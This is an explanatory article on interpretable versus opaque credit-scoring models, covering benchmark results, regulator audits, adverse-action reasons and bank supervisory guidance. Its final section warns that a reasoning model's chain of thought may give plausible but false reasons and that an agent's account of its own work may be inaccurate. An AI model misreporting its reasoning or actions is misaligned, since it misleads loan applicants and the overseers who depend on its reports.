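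Deriving readable rules from an opaque model is usually worse than choosing the rules directly. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a paper on customer targeting, shows that rules fitted to an opaque model reproduce its mistakes. Choosing rules directly for profit avoids this.

### How much opaque models add in credit

The best-known test used a dataset that FICO released for a 2018 competition in explainable machine learning. The dataset covers about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit lines, with 23 facts about each. The task is to predict who will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, so these borrowers were much riskier than a typical bank's.

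*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won a recognition award from FICO. The model sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, calculates a readable risk score for each group, and adds the weighted scores. Its AUC was 0.806, against 0.800 for both XGBoost and the best neural network. The difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that the bank would lose accuracy by choosing the readable model.

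Preparing the data mattered more than choosing between these models. When Chen and colleagues replaced each raw number with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the credit history was shorter than 48 months, XGBoost's AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.800 and logistic regression's from 0.771 to 0.801. However, one of the readable model's ten groups consists entirely of an outside risk estimate, so a person can see how many points that estimate adds but not how it was calculated.

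IBM's entry was simpler still, with two rules of three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was right 72 per cent of the time, while the best models reached about 74. A two-point difference means 200 more errors per 10,000 applicants. At the costs in the example, the lender would lose $160,000 if those errors were all good borrowers refused and $1.2 million if they were all defaulters accepted. Chen and colleagues also tested the method behind IBM's rules and got an AUC of only 0.621. A bank that charges riskier borrowers more needs to rank the applicants it accepts, which it cannot do with rules that give only a yes or no.

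The competition's judging favoured models that are easy to predict. Data scientists had to guess the model's answers from its explanations, with 70 per cent of the score for accuracy and 30 per cent for speed. The judging didn't test whether they could spot a wrong answer, and in the apartment-price experiments a readable formula did not help people do that.

Opaque models had a clearer lead in a larger US study by the nonprofit FinRegLab. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, compared XGBoost with logistic regression on credit-bureau records for accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. XGBoost raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883. At a 3 per cent risk cut-off, it approved 67.7 per cent of applicants, up from 65.2 per cent, and accepted at least 9 per cent fewer people who later defaulted.

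A lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 3 per cent is treating the loss from one default as equal to the profit on about 32 good loans. If 1 per cent of those approved default, XGBoost would accept about 256 more good borrowers and 6 fewer defaulters per 10,000 applicants. Together, these changes are worth the profit on about 450 good loans, or $360,000 at $800 per loan. At higher cut-offs, like those subprime lenders use, XGBoost increased approvals by less or reduced them, but it cut the number of defaulters accepted by more than it did at 3 per cent.

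Zhao and Cochran followed the loans for only 12 months, and their sample leaned towards people with good credit and higher incomes. They also used logistic regression as the only transparent model. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire found an even larger gap with the same kind of comparison on credit-card data from Taiwan, which they report in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). These are the AUCs from the three studies:

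| Data | Transparent model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity applicants | 0.806 (grouped scores) | 0.800 |
| US credit-bureau records | 0.865 (logistic regression) | 0.883 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.719 (logistic regression) | 0.775 |

On the FICO data, logistic regression on the raw numbers scored 0.035 lower than the grouped scores, so a better transparent model might close much of the gap in the other two rows. But boosted trees are no longer always the best opaque models, since TabPFN-3 has beaten CatBoost on most of the loan-default datasets tested.

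A lender can also keep boosted trees and rule out some of their faults, for example by requiring that higher debt never lowers the predicted risk. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested such constraints on five datasets with three boosting programs. The constraints typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.2 per cent on large datasets, and by 2 to 3 per cent on small ones with many constraints. The model is still opaque, but the lender knows that it cannot contain certain absurd patterns. A similar constraint would have blocked the asthma rule if someone had thought to apply it to asthma.

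Another compromise is to start with logistic regression and let boosted trees correct it. Kanziga and colleagues did this on the Taiwan data and matched XGBoost. For each person they calculated how much of the prediction came from the readable part:

readable share = |p| / (|p| + |correction|)

where p is the logistic regression's predicted risk. Only 6.3 per cent of people had a share of at least 90 per cent. They were mostly very risky borrowers, partly because the formula gives a higher share to anyone with a high p. Many people just above an 11.8 per cent cut-off would probably get a decision that depended heavily on the opaque correction.

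A model may also rely on its opaque part more for some groups than for others. In a test that used survey data from four East African countries to predict who had a bank account, the share of people for whom the opaque correction played a large part was 18 percentage points higher among rural than urban people. The difference between people with at most primary education and those with more was 32 points. This is not loan data, but a lender could run the same check to see which applicants it would struggle to give reasons to.

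### Simple models or targeted audits

When judging a lender's model, a regulator may care more than the lender does about losses in a recession, or about differences between groups. US lenders leave race and sex out of their models, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can still favour certain groups.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether such a regulator should limit lenders to simple models or allow complex ones and audit them. They assume that the regulator cannot understand a complex model in full and sees only a summary of it. The summary is a regression of the model's scores on a few variables, which shows how the score changes with each. An audit then works like this:

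1. The regulator chooses the variables for the summary and the values it will accept.
2. The lender picks the model that predicts repayment best among those whose summary has these values.
3. The resulting model follows the regulator's wishes in the part that the summary covers and the lender's wishes in everything else.

If the regulator instead requires a simple model, it controls the whole score, but the score can use only a few variables. The audit is better for the regulator when

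min E[(f − g − b·x)²] < min E[(g − c·z)²]

where f is the lender's ideal score, g is the regulator's, x is the set of variables in the audit, and z is the set allowed in the simple model. Each minimum is over the weights, b or c. The left side is the disagreement that the audit fails to cover, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model can't express.

The paper's example of a home-equity credit line can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants have a credit line. The lender wants to raise these applicants' predicted chance of repayment by 4 percentage points because they usually repay. The regulator wants to lower it by 6 points because they would struggle in a recession. The lender and regulator agree about past defaults, the only other variable. If the audit checks only past defaults, it misses the 10-point disagreement,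 so the left side is 0.10² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0021. A simple model based on past defaults leaves out the credit line, so the right side is 0.06² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0008, and the regulator should require the simple model. If the audit checks the credit line instead, the left side is zero and the audit is better.

Blattner and colleagues therefore recommend targeting an audit at the disagreement between regulator and lender. Most explanation tools are designed to summarise as much of a model's behaviour as possible, and the summary may leave out the part the regulator cares about. If the regulator and lender agree on each person's risk but care about different groups of borrowers, a complex model needs no audit, because the best prediction for each person is the same for both.

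One study ran tests on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables. The lender used either boosted trees or a regression with five variables, and it approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent. In one test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority applicants and others.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
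| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general audit | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted audit | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |
| Regression with five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |

The targeted audit nearly removed the gap, and the audited trees still predicted better than the regression. Both sides would prefer the audited trees to the simple model.

The other test, in which the regulator worried about a recession, was less favourable. The trees with a targeted audit had a smaller error than the lender's simple model in a bad economy (0.156 against 0.196) but a larger one in a good economy (0.125 against 0.104). Blattner and colleagues assumed that the lender puts a 20 per cent weight on the bad economy. Its average error is then 0.131 with the audited trees and 0.123 with its own simple model, so it would prefer the simple model. It would prefer the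 audited trees only if the alternative were the simple model that the regulator would choose.

The case for audits also depends on how good the simple model is. A regression with five variables is a weak baseline, and a stronger simple model, like the grouped scores on the FICO data, would make the right side of the condition smaller. The theory assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, that the audit summary is accurate, and that the lender has enough data to predict each person's risk correctly.

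The theory assumes that the lender's model is never mistaken and that the only problem is that the lender and the regulator want different things. This assumption matters most for hidden faults. Neither of them wants a model that misreads payment holidays, so an audit targeted at their disagreements would not be designed to check for that fault. Targeted audits work well for a known concern, such as a gap between groups, but a transparent model that someone actually reads is better when nobody knows what to look for.

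### Reasons for refusing a loan

Federal law in the United States requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit, as FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned that the reasons must be specific and accurate even when the lender uses complex AI, according to InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable*. Lenders would still have to give reasons if the bureau withdrew its warning, because the duty comes from statute.

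Even with a points table, the main reason for rejecting an applicant depends on whom the lender compares them with. Suppose a table gives up to 30 points for low card use and up to 20 for a long credit history, and a rejected applicant gets 10 and 5. Compared with a perfect applicant, this person scored 20 points lower on card use and 15 lower on history, so card use is the main reason. Compared with a typical accepted applicant, who gets 18 and 17, this person scored 8 points lower on card use and 12 lower on history, so history is the main reason.

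Boosted trees have the same problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) finds that their leading reason for a decision changes with the profile used for comparison. Their reasons are also harder to state because the effect of card use can depend on payment history and the age of the credit file. The paper distinguishes how much a fact moved the score from how much it improves the lender's estimate of default risk once the rest of the record is known. If high card use nearly always goes with late payments, it may move the score a lot but add little information. With a points table, the applicant can at least see the points and the comparison the lender used.

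Explanation tools can help a lender with an opaque model meet the duty. FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, including Blattner and Spiess, tested tools from seven vendors and several open-source tools on four credit-card models. The models ranged from a logistic regression with just over 40 variables to a neural network with several hundred. Some tools reliably identified the important variables even in complex models, but none was best at every regulatory task. A lender therefore has to test its tool on its own model, which adds to the cost of using an opaque one.

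This cost matters most to small lenders. If the opaque model costs $200,000 a year more to explain and validate than a points table, and gains $30 per applicant, a lender needs about 6,700 applicants a year to break even. A lender with 2,000 applicants would do better to keep the table, while one with 500,000 would gain $15 million before subtracting the extra $200,000.

### What bank supervisors expect

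On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

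The guidance does not require transparent models, but it treats complexity as a source of risk and expects more rigorous testing of models that are complex or important. For an important model, a bank should be able to show:

- why it chose the design, data and assumptions
- how the predictions compare with what borrowers later did
- how it will notice if the model gets worse
- that independent experts with the power to demand changes have examined it.

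For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. A bank that compares an opaque model with a good points table will also learn how much accuracy the opaque model adds. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor withholds the code. The bank should understand the design and check the results against its own outcomes, which many hospitals failed to do with Epic's sepsis model.

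The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Act will require developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. It will also require oversight by people who understand the system's limits, know about automation bias and can override its answers. Neither duty requires a model whose full decision rule a person can read. A bank could nominally meet the oversight duty by having loan officers approve each decision, but the experiments with human reviewers suggest this would catch few errors. Koklev notes that EU data-protection law already requires lenders to provide "meaningful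 information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world, addressed the trade-off in its September 2025 paper *Managing explanations*. The paper defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a person, and warns that deep learning and large language models are often difficult to explain. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reports that regulators may need to find a middle ground between performance and explainability if banks are to keep adopting AI. That would leave room for an opaque credit model that performs better, but a supervisor would still have to decide how much better it must be.

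### Reasoning models and agents in banks

Banks including Goldman Sachs and HSBC have used generative AI for tasks from back-office work to helping wealth managers advise clients (The Star, *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up*, 2025). In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told the G20 that authorities were at an early stage of tracking the risks of AI. It said that limited data and a lack of transparency made weaknesses in how firms govern their models especially hard to monitor (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025). In a later letter to the G20, the board's chair argued that regulators would be too late if they waited for a powerful model to cause systemic damage (PYMNTS, *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*).

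US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their new guidance, describing them as novel and rapidly evolving, and told banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. For now, regulators give US banks more detailed advice about a logistic regression than about an agent that can read an applicant's documents and change their account. Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, reported in May that the agencies planned a separate request for information on AI model risk.

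The exclusion does not remove the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan. A bank that copied its reasons from a reasoning model's chain of thought could give applicants plausible but false ones. The bank can check for this by changing one detail, such as the neighbourhood, in many past applications, as Bürger and colleagues did with the thyroid cases.

If the bank uses an agent, it should also keep its own record of which files the agent opened and what it changed, because the agent's account of its work may be wrong. Decisions are easier to check and explain if the bank uses the language model only to read documents, for example to find an applicant's income on a payslip, and leaves the decision to a points table. Staff can then compare a sample of the extracted incomes with the payslips, and the reasons for a refusal come from the table.
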